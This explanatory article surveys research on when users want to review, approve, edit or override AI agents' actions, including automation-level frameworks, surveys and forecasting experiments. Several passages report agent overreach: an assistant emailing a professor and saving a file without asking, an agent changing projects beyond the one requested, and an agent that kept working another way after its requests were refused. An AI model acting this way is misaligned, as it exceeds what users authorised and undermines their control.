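# When people want to review, edit or override what an AI assistant does for them

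## What it means to control an assistant that acts for you

An AI assistant, or agent, is a program that carries out actions for a user, such as booking travel, sending messages, filling in forms and changing files. With a chatbot that only answers questions, users can review the answer before they act on it, but they can review an assistant's actions in advance only if its designers build in a way to do so. Researchers who study user control ask when people want to check, correct, approve, stop or reverse what the software does, and how these options affect trust, satisfaction and results.

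Suppose an employee in Boston has to meet a client in Charlotte. She forwards the email thread about the meeting to her assistant and tells it to book the trip. The assistant first has to get details from the thread: the cities, the date, the cabin her company pays for, and the card to charge. These are extracted inputs, details that an assistant takes from a conversation or document and uses in an action. If the thread mentions both the 21st and the 22nd of May and the assistant picks the wrong one, she will miss the meeting even if every later step goes perfectly.

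The assistant then plans to search for flights, book one, reserve a hotel near the client's office, put both in the calendar, and email the client an arrival time. The user may be happy with every step except the email.

Then the assistant starts to act, which it does through tool calls, structured requests that make other software do something. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how language-model agents cope with emotional customers, includes a flight on this very route. In simplified form, the call that books it looks like this:

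```
book_reservation(flight=HAT277, date=2024-05-22,
                 cabin=business, payment=credit_card, insurance=no)
```

The name before the bracket specifies the operation, and each field holds one value. An earlier call in the same test case ran a free search for flights and found two with business-class seats, one at 2 pm for $295 and one at 7 pm for $270. The booking call spends money and requires a value for insurance, even if the traveller has never mentioned insurance. The assistant makes an approval request if it shows her the booking and waits for her to allow or deny it.

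She can also watch the task as it runs and stop it partway. When it ends, she can check the finished result (a ticket, a hotel room, a calendar entry, perhaps a sent email). So she can step in at five points: the extracted inputs, the plan, the single action, the running task and the finished result.

To review an assistant's work is to look at what it has done or proposes, without necessarily changing it. To edit is to change part of it, such as the date, and let the assistant carry on from the corrected version. To approve is to allow a proposed action before it happens. To override is to replace the assistant's choice with one's own, as when the assistant picks the 7 pm flight and the user takes the one at 2 pm. To interrupt is to halt a task that is already running, and to undo is to reverse an action that has already happened. Undoing is the least dependable of these. A user can delete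 a calendar entry without harm, but cancelling a ticket may cost a fee, and a client may already have read an email the assistant sent.

In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe a Microsoft research prototype that offers most of this. Their example is an employee who books a shuttle to work. She corrects the booking link and clarifies the pick-up spot in an editable plan, interrupts the assistant while it is using the web browser so that she can choose a different seat, enters her payment details, and approves the booking. Afterwards she traces the assistant's actions to check that it booked the right shuttle. The six mechanisms they list do not include undoing. They expect early correction to save time, because a task can run for minutes or hours before a misunderstanding shows. They also tried to have the assistant interrupt its user as rarely as possible, but they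 admit that they had no reliable signal for when an interruption is right and settled the rule by trying the system out.

### Levels of automation

People were asking how much a machine should do on its own long before AI assistants existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, describes ten levels of automation. They range from a person making every decision and performing every action to the machine doing both. At one intermediate level, the machine acts only after a person approves, and at another it acts unless a person vetoes in time. These two levels differ when the person doesn't respond. If a traveller goes to lunch with a flight booking pending, an assistant that needs approval won't book the flight, but one that only allows a veto will.

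Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the single scale of automation with one in which each of four functions can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. An assistant could collect and rank every flight to Charlotte by itself, but only suggest one and leave the payment to the user. They thought the choice of levels mattered because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A traveller who no longer compares flights has to judge the assistant's comparison instead, which is not always easier.

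Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, applied the idea to AI and named each level after the user's role. An operator directs all the work, and the assistant helps on request. A collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time. A consultant gives feedback and can pause the assistant, but may have no way to edit its output or take over. An approver only resolves obstacles the assistant cannot, such as a missing password, and approves consequential actions. An observer can read the logs and press an off-switch. Feng and colleagues keep the model, tools and request the same across all five levels to show that autonomy is a design choice and doesn't follow automatically from capability, so a very capable assistant that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy.

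That seems right in design terms, but the test they propose for assigning a level makes it less clear. The tester starts with no user involvement and adds more until the assistant passes a set share of tasks, so an assistant could get a low level either because its designers made it wait for permission or because it could not pass enough tasks alone.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) covers both this scale, by Feng and colleagues, and an earlier one by Morris and colleagues, but "consultant" means something different in each. Feng and colleagues use it for a person whose assistant has taken the lead, while Morris and colleagues, whose labels describe the AI instead of the user, use it for an AI that helps only when a person invokes it.

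Levels of autonomy have been used to classify risk and to design experiments. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts the five user roles and pairs higher autonomy with stricter governance. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) compares three levels in an experiment where an assistant wrote messages for participants. Depending on the condition, the assistant always needed the participant's approval or edits before sending, needed approval only when it detected potentially sensitive information, or sent everything itself. In the second condition, the user's control depends on the detector, because a message is sent without review if the detector misses the sensitive information in it.

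Levels of automation may not predict much about real work. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, agree with critics who see a frustrating gap between what such models predict and what happens in complex systems. They want research to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems of people who design real operating environments. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. The levels give designers a useful vocabulary, but no grounds for assuming that moving from one level to the next will improve anything in particular.

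### The 1997 debate over delegation

A single scale also implies that more automation must mean less human control. In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, Shneiderman and Maes (1997) debated a closely related idea at two conferences. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, argued for direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the effect within about a tenth of a second and can reverse each step. Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, argued for software agents that learn a person's preferences and act on them while the person does something else.

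Maes argued that people overloaded with work on computers would need to delegate some of it, as they do to a travel agent. Computers now connected people to a vast, changing network, and their users were no longer trained professionals. She was willing to give up some control in return for this help. Even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she said, she would still want somebody else to fix it.

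Shneiderman was mainly concerned with responsibility. He thought that people can answer for the outcome when they can see and predict what the software will do, and that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents let everyone avoid responsibility. During the debate, Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A colleague photographed the event with it, and most of his pictures were blurred because he did not know that the camera focused only on the centre of the frame. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining this, but also the photographer and perhaps the manufacturer. He also warned that operators in cockpits and nuclear control rooms switch off automation whose behaviour they cannot predict, even when it could have helped.

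Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the framing of their debate suggested. Maes called agents a complement to good interfaces and insisted that users be able to bypass the agents. Shneiderman accepted adaptive software "below the table" as long as what the user saw stayed predictable, and he said he favoured automation that preserved people's sense of control and their responsibility.

The kind of task divided them most. Maes had deliberately worked on problems where a mistake does little harm, such as recommending the wrong web page, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that are always right. Wrongly buying a non-refundable ticket or emailing a client can do more harm, so her case for loose control does not carry over to much of what assistants do now. Her own agents worked within limits when they handled users' money. In Kasbah, a marketplace at MIT, a student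 could tell an agent to ask $12 for a CD, go no lower than $9 and take up to two months. A similar control today is the standing rule, with which the user decides in advance whether the assistant may take a whole kind of action freely, must ask first or may never take it. Eric Horvitz later described the choice between acting and asking as a comparison of their expected downsides.

### What researchers measure

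Shneiderman ended by calling for studies of real users doing real tasks that measured performance first and satisfaction second. Most later disputes about control depend on which measure a study used.

| Measure | What it means | How researchers get it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | How far people say they trust the assistant | A rating, usually after a task |
| Calibrated trust | Trusting the assistant when it is right and distrusting it when it is wrong | A comparison of people's reliance with the correct answer, case by case |
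| Perceived control | How much control users say they have | A rating |
| Satisfaction | How content people are with the assistant or the result | A rating, or a choice between two versions |
| Workload | The effort and attention that the task takes from the user | A rating of effort |
| Time | How long the task takes, or how long it occupies the user | A clock |
| Task success | Whether the result is what the user asked for | A check of the result, for the assistant alone or for user and assistant together |

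Calibrated trust is the hardest to measure, and an average can hide its absence. If an assistant gets 18 of 20 bookings right, a user who approves all 20 makes the correct decision 90 percent of the time but catches neither of the bad ones. Researchers therefore have to score users' decisions separately for the cases the assistant got right and the cases it got wrong.

One control can easily move two of these measures in opposite directions. If the assistant asks for approval before every step of the Charlotte trip, the traveller will probably feel more in control, but she will also spend more time and effort. If she has stopped reading the requests by the eighth one (approval fatigue), the trip turns out no better. A stop button that nobody presses can raise perceived control without affecting the result. A screen that reveals that the assistant got a date wrong may lower stated trust, which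 is an improvement in that case because the lower trust is warranted. Both speakers in 1997 passed over the difference between feeling in control and having control. Maes, for example, wanted a user who "feels in control or has control".

Measures of preference and speed sometimes agree. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) compared a single check at the end of a task with checkpoints, which are planned pauses for the user to look over the work so far. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred checkpoints, and tasks took 13.54 percent less time with them. But more checks may not always be better. In a preliminary study, one participant said that checking every step would be worse than doing the job alone.

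Users can also be dissatisfied when an assistant completes a task successfully. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, for five everyday jobs, including writing and sending an email to a professor. After each job, the students separately rated seven things, including success, trust, the wish for the assistant to ask first and the need to check the result by hand. Some rated the output a success but still regretted the delegation because the assistant had acted without showing them the action first. This is overreach, an action that goes beyond what the user asked for, even if the assistant does it correctly. The students' stated trust also varied from task to task. Pochampally and colleagues write that the students "calibrated" their trust to each task, but showing calibration in the stricter sense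 would require comparing those ratings with how often the assistant was right.

### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers can use surveys to ask many people cheaply what they want from an assistant, including for actions that no product yet performs. Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, asked 126 people, nearly all in Germany, how much autonomy a car's assistant should have for each of 14 functions. On their scale, 0 meant the user acts without help, 2 meant the system needs the user's approval, 3 meant the user can veto the action, and 4 meant the system simply acts. Average answers ranged from 0.53 for starting a movie to 2.77 for a weather update, which supports the idea that the right level differs by function. But differences between functions accounted for only 20 percent of the variation in the answers. Differences between people accounted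 for another 20 percent, and the remaining 60 percent was a mix of individual taste about particular functions and noise. The questions described no driving situation and no car carried out any of the functions, so the answers record preferences, which may differ from what people would do.

In a simulated task, participants work with a mock-up or a scripted assistant. The researchers decide where the errors occur, so they can measure exactly who catches which one, and they can give two groups the same errors with different controls. However, the participants have nothing at stake. Some teams also simulate the user, as Mozannar and colleagues did in some of their prototype tests. Such a test can show how much well-timed help improves an assistant's performance, but not whether a busy person would give that help.

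Laboratory studies with a live assistant expose participants to real errors and delays, but their samples are small and narrow. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), twelve employees of a large technology firm ran three tasks at once in Magentic-UI. The researchers recorded whether the person and assistant together got each task right, and used a separate questionnaire to collect opinions of the system's usability. Pochampally and colleagues gave OpenClaw real access to files and email, but the documents were invented, the email account was a test account, and all the participants were undergraduates in the same subject. People with their own money and reputation at risk could well be more cautious than these participants, or less cautious after a few months of daily use.

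Usage logs record which of an assistant's requests people approved or denied in their own work, when they interrupted it, and whether they turned on auto-approve, a setting that lets the assistant act without asking about each action. Logs can cover far more people than any laboratory study, over months, with real consequences. But users choose their own settings, so a difference between those who use auto-approve and those who don't may come from the people or their tasks rather than the setting. Logs also omit users' reasons, so forty approvals in a row could mean that the user's trust is well placed or that they have stopped reading. The time between request and click helps a little, since nobody reads a long request in half a second, but a long delay doesn't show that the user was reading, because they may have been away.

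## Which actions people want to approve first

An assistant that asked for approval before every step would be of little use, so its designers have to decide when it should ask. People mostly want to approve an action first when they cannot undo it, when someone else will see it, or when it involves their money or private data. They also want the assistant to ask when their instruction was ambiguous and when the task is new to them. These reasons overlap. For example, buying a non-refundable ticket spends money and cannot be undone, and sending an email cannot be undone and reaches another person, so wanting to approve either one does not show which feature people care about.

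### Emailing a professor

The sharpest contrast between actions comes from Pochampally and colleagues, whose 20 students gave the assistant OpenClaw five jobs each. It had to find a tuition deadline in a folder of mixed documents, write and send an email asking a professor for clarification, compare three internship offers and recommend one, plan two days around assignments and a work shift, and work out which version of an assignment was the final one and whether anything was missing from the submission. The students' average ratings, from 1 to 5, were:

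| Job | Success | Trust | Supervision needed | Usefulness | Knowing what it would do | Wish for it to ask first | Need to check by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.05 | 4.30 | 4.00 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Send the email | 3.70 | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.45 | 3.20 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Recommend an internship | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.10 | 4.35 | 3.50 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan the schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.15 | 4.05 | 3.75 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
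| Check the submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.35 | 4.25 | 3.70 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

The students trusted the assistant least with the email, and their wish to approve its work first was about two points higher for the email than for the other four jobs. The difference in the wish for approval was statistically significant against each of the other jobs, and the difference in trust was significant against all but the schedule. Ratings for supervision, for knowing in advance what the assistant would do and for checking by hand did not differ significantly, though a sample of 20 could easily miss a moderate difference. Apparently the students wanted the assistant to stop once, before sending the email, but did not want to watch it much more closely while it worked.

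All 20 students commented that the assistant had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One had told it to send the email as soon as it had a draft, but still thought it should have waited, because they might have wanted to add or leave out a detail.

Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret. The user knows what the assistant did and accepts that it did it competently, but regrets that it acted without explicit permission. They distinguish this from the disappointment of trusting a system that then makes a mistake, and from automation surprise, which is pilots' confusion when cockpit automation does something correct but unexpected. Showing the user the draft first might prevent the regret, but a better-written email or an explanation afterwards would not.

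A milder form appeared in the scheduling job, where the assistant saved the schedule as a file without saying so, which surprised 8 of the 20 students. Saving the file was more clearly overreach than sending the email, because sending the email was part of the job.

Some of the lost trust may still be ordinary disappointment with the result. The students also rated the email lowest for success, and they disagreed about its success more than about any other job's. But disappointment doesn't easily explain why they wanted the assistant to ask for approval. They rated the schedule only 0.6 points higher than the email for success, but 2.1 points lower on wanting the assistant to ask.

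### Irreversibility, visibility and stakes

Pochampally and colleagues argue that the students withdrew their trust because an action was both irreversible and visible to others, rather than because of its stakes alone. Their main evidence is the submission check, which they had classed as the job with the highest stakes because an error could lead a student to hand in the wrong version of a graded assignment. Of the five jobs, it was the one the students least wanted to approve first.

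This comparison is unfair because the assistant never submitted anything. It only named a file, which the student could open before acting on the answer. Like the internship recommendation, this was advice about something important. The researchers also classed the submission check as irreversible when they designed the tasks, and if that label were right, their result would count against irreversibility as much as against stakes. In a proper test of stakes, the assistant would have handed in the assignment.

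The study supports a narrower claim, that high stakes alone do not make people want an approval request when the assistant only gives advice. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the email differed from the submission check in several ways, including reversibility, visibility, the kind of action and the social consequences. Every student also did the jobs in the same order, so the email was always the second thing they saw the assistant do and the first that reached another person. Their version of OpenClaw sent the email without showing a draft, so the 4.65 partly reflects how students felt about that design.

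One proposed experiment would vary reversibility and visibility separately while keeping the stakes constant. For instance, an assistant could send a message that the user can recall for ten minutes, or permanently delete a note that nobody else has seen. So far, the evidence on each feature alone comes mostly from what people say they prefer.

The best source on irreversible actions that no one else sees is *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permissions they give to AI agents, then surveyed a wider group of 115 people, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Deleting a file is usually a private act, but 69.2 percent of those 107 said they were less likely to allow it than other requests, and 23.4 percent said they would never allow it. One interviewee, whose agent had once asked to delete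 the entire C drive, preferred to do any justified deletion personally. The same interviewee kept backups and used Git, which stores earlier versions of files, to recover from mistakes. The same delete command can be reversible or permanent, depending on whether another copy of the file exists.

Whether other people will see an action also seems to matter by itself. In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, a study led by researchers at Apple, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 20 employees of a large technology company to use what appeared to be an assistant that operates websites. A researcher in another room was actually moving the mouse, so the team could produce errors and risky moments on demand. Participants either booked holiday rentals or shopped online, and each went through six tasks, including one purchase and one that involved contacting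 somebody. When the assistant was about to start a voice call with customer service, one participant found it "a bit scary" and wanted it to ask first whether this was a good time. The caller can hang up and the call commits nobody to anything, but it does involve another person.

### Private data

Of the 107 practitioners surveyed, 98.1 percent were more willing to give an agent read-only access than other kinds of access. Yet 61.7 percent of the same group said they would never give it sensitive data, so at least 64 people held both views. The views are compatible because reading a file does not change it, but nobody can take information back once it has gone somewhere else. Smaller shares said they would never give an agent email and other personal information (58.9 percent) or administrator access to the machine (56.1 percent).

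Some people Salerno and colleagues interviewed were worried about the company behind the agent as well as the agent itself. They wondered where the company sent their code and whether it used the code to train models. An approval request does little to address this worry, because people who would never grant access want the assistant to stay out, and asking them each time only gives them more chances to grant access by mistake.

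Most assistants need some personal information to be useful, though, which raises the question of when they should ask before sharing it. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* reports the largest experiment on this question. Each of its 450 American participants first listed three things they did not want the other people in a conversation to know. The assistant then wrote messages for them in a simulated group chat with two colleagues or two relatives. For 150 participants, the assistant could use everything they had entered, including the secrets, and it put at least one secret into a message for each of them.

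The researchers split the 150 participants evenly among the three levels of autonomy. People who approved only the messages flagged as sensitive were less concerned about privacy than those who approved every message, by 0.79 points on a 7-point scale. They also reported more trust, and they felt more in control even though they had fewer opportunities to intervene.

It is much less clear that selective asking protected people better. Of the 50 people in each group, 34 (68 percent) noticed a leak when asked selectively, 31 (62 percent) when they approved everything, and 29 (58 percent) when they only watched. The researchers conclude that selective asking helps people notice leaks, but the three-person gap between the first two groups could easily be chance. Of the 34 who noticed a leak in the selective group, 28 then removed at least one private detail, compared with 30 of the 31 in the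 group that approved everything. Selective asking seems to have given about the same protection with fewer requests, and it felt considerably better.

The detector in the experiment rarely raised a false alarm but missed about one disclosure in six, and people who experienced a miss trusted the assistant less. The researchers replaced 14 participants for whom the detector had failed in more serious ways, so the results apply to selective asking when it mostly works.

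When the assistant has no personal information to leak, selective asking may make people more concerned about privacy than approving every message does. Adding up the published coefficients for this case gives a difference of about one point. Perhaps a request that appears only as a privacy warning alarms people who would otherwise not have thought about privacy.

### Money, ambiguity and unfamiliar tasks

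People who are nervous about payments may still want the assistant to do most of the work. One participant in the study by Cheng and colleagues wanted it to complete every step of a purchase, including logging in and adding the payment method, but stop just before the final click. Another insisted that it always ask before buying anything they couldn't cancel. A third thought that people would let an assistant pay for a pizza once it had got a few orders right, but would hesitate over larger sums. That was a guess about other people, made in a session where a researcher posed as the assistant, and purchase records would help test it.

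Participants disagreed about how the assistant should handle ambiguity. Some wanted it to guess when the alternatives barely differed, and one compared it to a human assistant, who would know which city the boss was in. Others objected that a wrong guess can hide the fact that there was a choice. Someone looking for one product might end up on the page of a similarly named one and never learn that the first existed. People worried about this most when they were exploring and had not yet decided what they wanted.

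In the Charlotte example, the two possible dates in the email thread lead to quite different trips, so the assistant should ask which one the user meant. It can choose between two aisle seats by itself. It should ask about the date before filling in the booking, even if it will also need permission to pay.

Unfamiliarity can make people want closer control of a task even when the stakes are low. One participant gave the example of registering a new bus card, which they wanted the assistant to go through step by step because they had never done it before. Participants were more relaxed about delegating on familiar pages, perhaps because people who know a website well can more easily notice when something has gone wrong.

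The practitioners also considered whether a request fitted the task. An unexpected request made 63.6 percent pay closer attention, and 67.3 percent were less likely to allow one that did not match the task. Most were more likely to grant permission when the possible damage had been limited beforehand, either by an isolated environment (82.2 percent) or by clear bounds on access (81.3 percent). A fixed list of dangerous commands would miss most of these distinctions, because a command that is routine in one task can be alarming in another.

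Granting or refusing permission also controls an agent less than users sometimes assume. Salerno and colleagues interviewed one user who gave an agent access to a whole workspace, asked it to change one project, and found that it had changed others too. Another user refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. This user could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Refusing an action does not show the agent whether the user objects to that action alone or to the whole approach.

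Both studies drew on people who work in technology. Salerno and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and social media, which probably attracted people with strong views on permissions. They also relied on self-reported habits. Cheng and colleagues report what individual participants said and do not claim to know how common each view is. They decline to recommend particular designs because they consider the field too young.

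### What polls add

Polls reach a much wider public and find large majorities for approval, but the size of the majority depends heavily on the question. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that gathers public views on AI, surveyed 1,000 people from around 70 countries. In its report, *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, around eight in ten preferred systems that ask before acting, even if this makes them slower. The report names no funder and paraphrases the question, which it describes as being about high-stakes settings "like handling money, suggesting medical actions, or organizing family logistics". People who heard "high-stakes" first were likely to favour caution, so the result is little guide to whether they would want to approve a minor action such as renaming a file. The question, as paraphrased, also didn't mention how many approval requests they would get each day.

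Blackbox's *The Delegation Contract* reports a poll of 1,050 consumers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. In it, 77 percent preferred human approval before an agent acts, while 47 percent wanted to approve every financial transaction themselves. At least 30 percent of the sample therefore wanted approval in general but not for every payment. When asked about approval in general, people probably think of the actions that worry them rather than every action.

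Sumsub, which sells identity verification, commissioned that poll, and Blackbox describes a preference for verified agents as its clearest signal. The finding may well be true, but it favors Sumsub's business. Blackbox also paraphrases its questions. One asked what people would do after an assistant made a costly mistake, such as booking a non-refundable hotel for the wrong date. Only 14 percent would stop using the assistant, 55 percent would keep it but no longer let it handle money, and 31 percent would carry on as before.

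One study used a deliberative forum to try to get more considered answers. According to Stanford CDDRL, the university's centre for research on democracy and development, 503 people in the United States and India took part in November 2025. They received balanced information, questioned experts and discussed the issues in small groups. Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* names Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal as the companies involved, all of which have a commercial interest in people accepting agents. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants supported agents for repetitive or lower-risk tasks, were cautious about complex medical and financial ones, and became more open to autonomy with safeguards such as a final approval. This result fits the other studies better than a demand to approve every action would.

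### Sorting eight everyday actions

A designer could turn this evidence into three defaults: the assistant may simply act, may act and then report what it did, or must ask first. These can only be defaults because people differ, as Zepf and colleagues found in their survey about car assistants.

| Action | Default | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder the user has named | Act | The students' wish for approval averaged 2.85 for this job (Pochampally and colleagues), and nearly all practitioners were more willing to allow read-only access (Salerno and colleagues) |
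| Compare three flights and recommend one | Act | The internship recommendation drew the highest trust, 3.95, and a wish for approval of only 2.50 (Pochampally and colleagues) |
| Put a flight in the user's own calendar | Act and report | The schedule drew a wish for approval of 2.55, but the unannounced file surprised 8 of 20 students (Pochampally and colleagues) |
| Correct a document that keeps its old versions | Act and report | Practitioners were more willing when access had clear bounds, and one relied on backups to recover from mistakes (Salerno and colleagues) |
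| Email a client | Ask first | The professor's email drew a wish for approval of 4.65, and all 20 students objected to the missing check (Pochampally and colleagues) |
| Buy a non-refundable ticket | Ask first | A participant wanted the assistant always to ask before such a purchase (Cheng and colleagues), and 47 percent of consumers wanted to approve every payment (Blackbox) |
| Send relatives a message that mentions the user's health | Ask first | Asking about flagged messages lowered privacy concern when the assistant had secrets to leak (*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*) |
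| Order the user's usual $15 lunch | Ask first, until the user sets a spending limit | One participant expected people to delegate small orders after a few successes (Cheng and colleagues), but nearly half of consumers wanted to approve every payment (Blackbox) |

The placement of the email has the strongest support, because the students were reacting to something an assistant had just done in front of them, although it used a test account to send the message. The two placements under "act and report" have the weakest support. None of these studies compared an assistant that reports its small changes with one that makes them silently, so the evidence comes from the students' annoyance about the file and from participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues who wanted a short summary at the end instead of constant updates.

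An assistant may need approval before it corrects a document, because 76.6 percent of the practitioners said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. The assistant should ask first if colleagues share the document or if it is the only copy.

Asking before ordering the lunch is cautious, but many users will soon find it tiresome. They can set a spending limit when they no longer want to be asked, although people who can set such rules don't always use them to reduce the number of requests. The limit should cover only the usual order. If the restaurant has doubled its price, or the assistant can't tell whether to deliver to the office or the user's home, it needs to ask again.

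## What being able to change the result does to acceptance and satisfaction

A user who can only allow or deny a proposed action has to accept the assistant's version or do the job without the assistant. If she can also change the proposal, she may be more willing to use an assistant that she knows makes mistakes. Most of the evidence for this comes from forecasting experiments, in which a statistical model replaces the assistant. Researchers can compare the forecasts with what happened, so they can also check whether people's changes helped.

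### The forecasting experiments

Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to use an algorithm they know to be imperfect, even when it is more accurate than the human alternative. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake.

The same researchers then tried letting people change the forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people in a university laboratory to predict the percentile ranks of 20 high-school seniors on a standardized math test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They learned that a statistical model used the same nine facts and missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most then had to decide whether to rely on the model or on their own predictions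 for the whole task. The experiment varied how much they could change the model's forecasts if they chose it. A second experiment, with 816 people online, set tighter limits on those changes.

| Experiment | Changes allowed to people who chose the model | Share who chose it | Average change they made, in percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | None | 32% | – |
| Laboratory | Overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | 5.29 |
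| Laboratory | Adjust each forecast by up to 10 | 76% | 4.71 |
| Online | None | 47% | – |
| Online | Adjust each forecast by up to 10 | 71% | 5.00 |
| Online | Adjust each forecast by up to 5 | 71% | 2.61 |
| Online | Adjust each forecast by up to 2 | 68% | 1.33 |

Almost as many people chose to use the forecasts when they could adjust them by up to 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by up to 10, even though a change of 2 does little to correct a forecast that is off by 17.5. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control rather than more control. They did not test limits below 2 or above 10, so people may still care about the amount of control outside that range.

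People who could adjust the forecasts also made smaller errors and earned larger bonuses, because more of them used the model instead of relying on their own judgement, which was far more likely to be badly wrong. The adjustments often made the model's forecasts worse.

A third experiment, with 818 people, shows this more clearly because everyone had to use the model for the first ten forecasts. Half the participants had to use its forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could adjust them freely. People who could change nothing were less satisfied with the process than the other two groups, but their forecasts were significantly more accurate than those of people who could adjust freely. Accuracy hardly differed between people who could change nothing and those who could make limited adjustments. Participants rated their satisfaction before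 they learned how well they had done, so the extra satisfaction came from the process and not from better results.

After seeing their results, participants chose a method for ten more forecasts. Of those who had been able to make adjustments, 30 percent chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12 percent of those who had not. Having had control may make people more willing to give it up later. The difference could also arise because the people without control had made no forecasts of their own, so they had no evidence of how inaccurate their own forecasts would be.

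People want to adjust forecasts from other people as well as from machines. In a further experiment, letting people adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose an algorithm's forecasts from 46 to 69 percent and the share who chose another person's from 21 to 41 percent.

### When control improves accuracy

Whether control helps depends on what people would do without it. Let *p* be the share of people who would use the model if they could not change it, and *q* the share who would use it if they could. Let *M* be the model's average error, *A* the error after people adjust it, and *H* the error of people working alone. The average error is then:

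```
without control:  p × M + (1 − p) × H
with control:     q × A + (1 − q) × H
```

In the last ten forecasts of the third experiment, people who used the model unchanged missed by 18.2 percentiles on average, compared with 20.25 for those who adjusted it freely and 24.5 for those who worked alone. If letting people adjust the forecasts raises use of the model from 32 to 76 percent, as it did in the laboratory, the average error falls from about 22.5 to 21.3. But if 60 percent would have used the model anyway, the average error without adjustments is 20.7, so letting people adjust freely makes the forecasts worse. This calculation is rough, because participants chose their own methods and the 76 percent figure applied to limited adjustments. People who made limited adjustments missed by 17.9 percentiles, about the same as the model alone, so limiting adjustments seems to prevent most of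 the loss in accuracy.

These numbers do not apply directly to an assistant that books travel. In the forecasting task, the person and the model had the same nine facts about each student, but a user often has information the assistant doesn't have. The traveller to Charlotte may have settled the date with her client by phone, and could then correct an error that no assistant could find in the email thread. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that large adjustments can improve accuracy when people have information the algorithm lacks. The right flight also depends partly on what the traveller wants, so she cannot be wrong about it the way a forecaster can be wrong about a test score. She could still make the trip worse, for example by leaving too little time to get from the airport to the client's office.

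A limited adjustment is also hard to define for an assistant. People can adjust a forecast by 2 percentiles, but a booking on the wrong date is useless unless the user can change the date freely. Limits make more sense for choices along a scale, such as a budget or a departure time.

### Replications and contrary results

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different task. Their 280 participants predicted how many bikes people would rent in a given hour, and learned that a model's predictions were off by 80 bikes on average. When participants could adjust the predictions by up to 50 bikes, 73.9 percent chose to use the model, compared with 51.1 percent when they could change nothing. Their average error was also lower, at 109.5 bikes versus 128.3. Participants who could use the predictions however they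 liked had an average error of 100.0 bikes, but the difference between them and the group limited to 50-bike adjustments could easily be due to chance.

Bohlen and colleagues also showed half the participants how the model used each piece of information, such as the temperature and the time of day. Of this half, 63.9 percent chose the model, compared with 60.2 percent of the others, a difference that was not significant. Explaining the model therefore had much less effect on acceptance than letting people change its output. However, the explanations were general charts that participants saw once, before they knew they would have to choose. The researchers estimate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to detect an effect on accuracy as small as the one they observed.

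What people can change also seems to matter. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* confirms that letting people alter an algorithm's output by even a few percent reduces aversion, but reports only a limited effect from letting them influence its design. However, a review passage in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites research in which letting forecasters choose a model and its settings increased satisfaction and reduced later adjustments. These forecasters could not always pick the best model, but they were often good at avoiding the worst.

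Some researchers have found no aversion to algorithms. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, gave 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, the same task of predicting math scores. Participants had to choose between a model's forecasts and equally accurate ones from another person, and could not work alone. Even when they could not change the forecasts, they chose the model 66 percent of the time. Being able to adjust the forecasts raised this by 7 percentage points and made participants more confident in their answers, but it also increased the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. Because the model and the person were equally accurate, choosing the model more often could not reduce the error.

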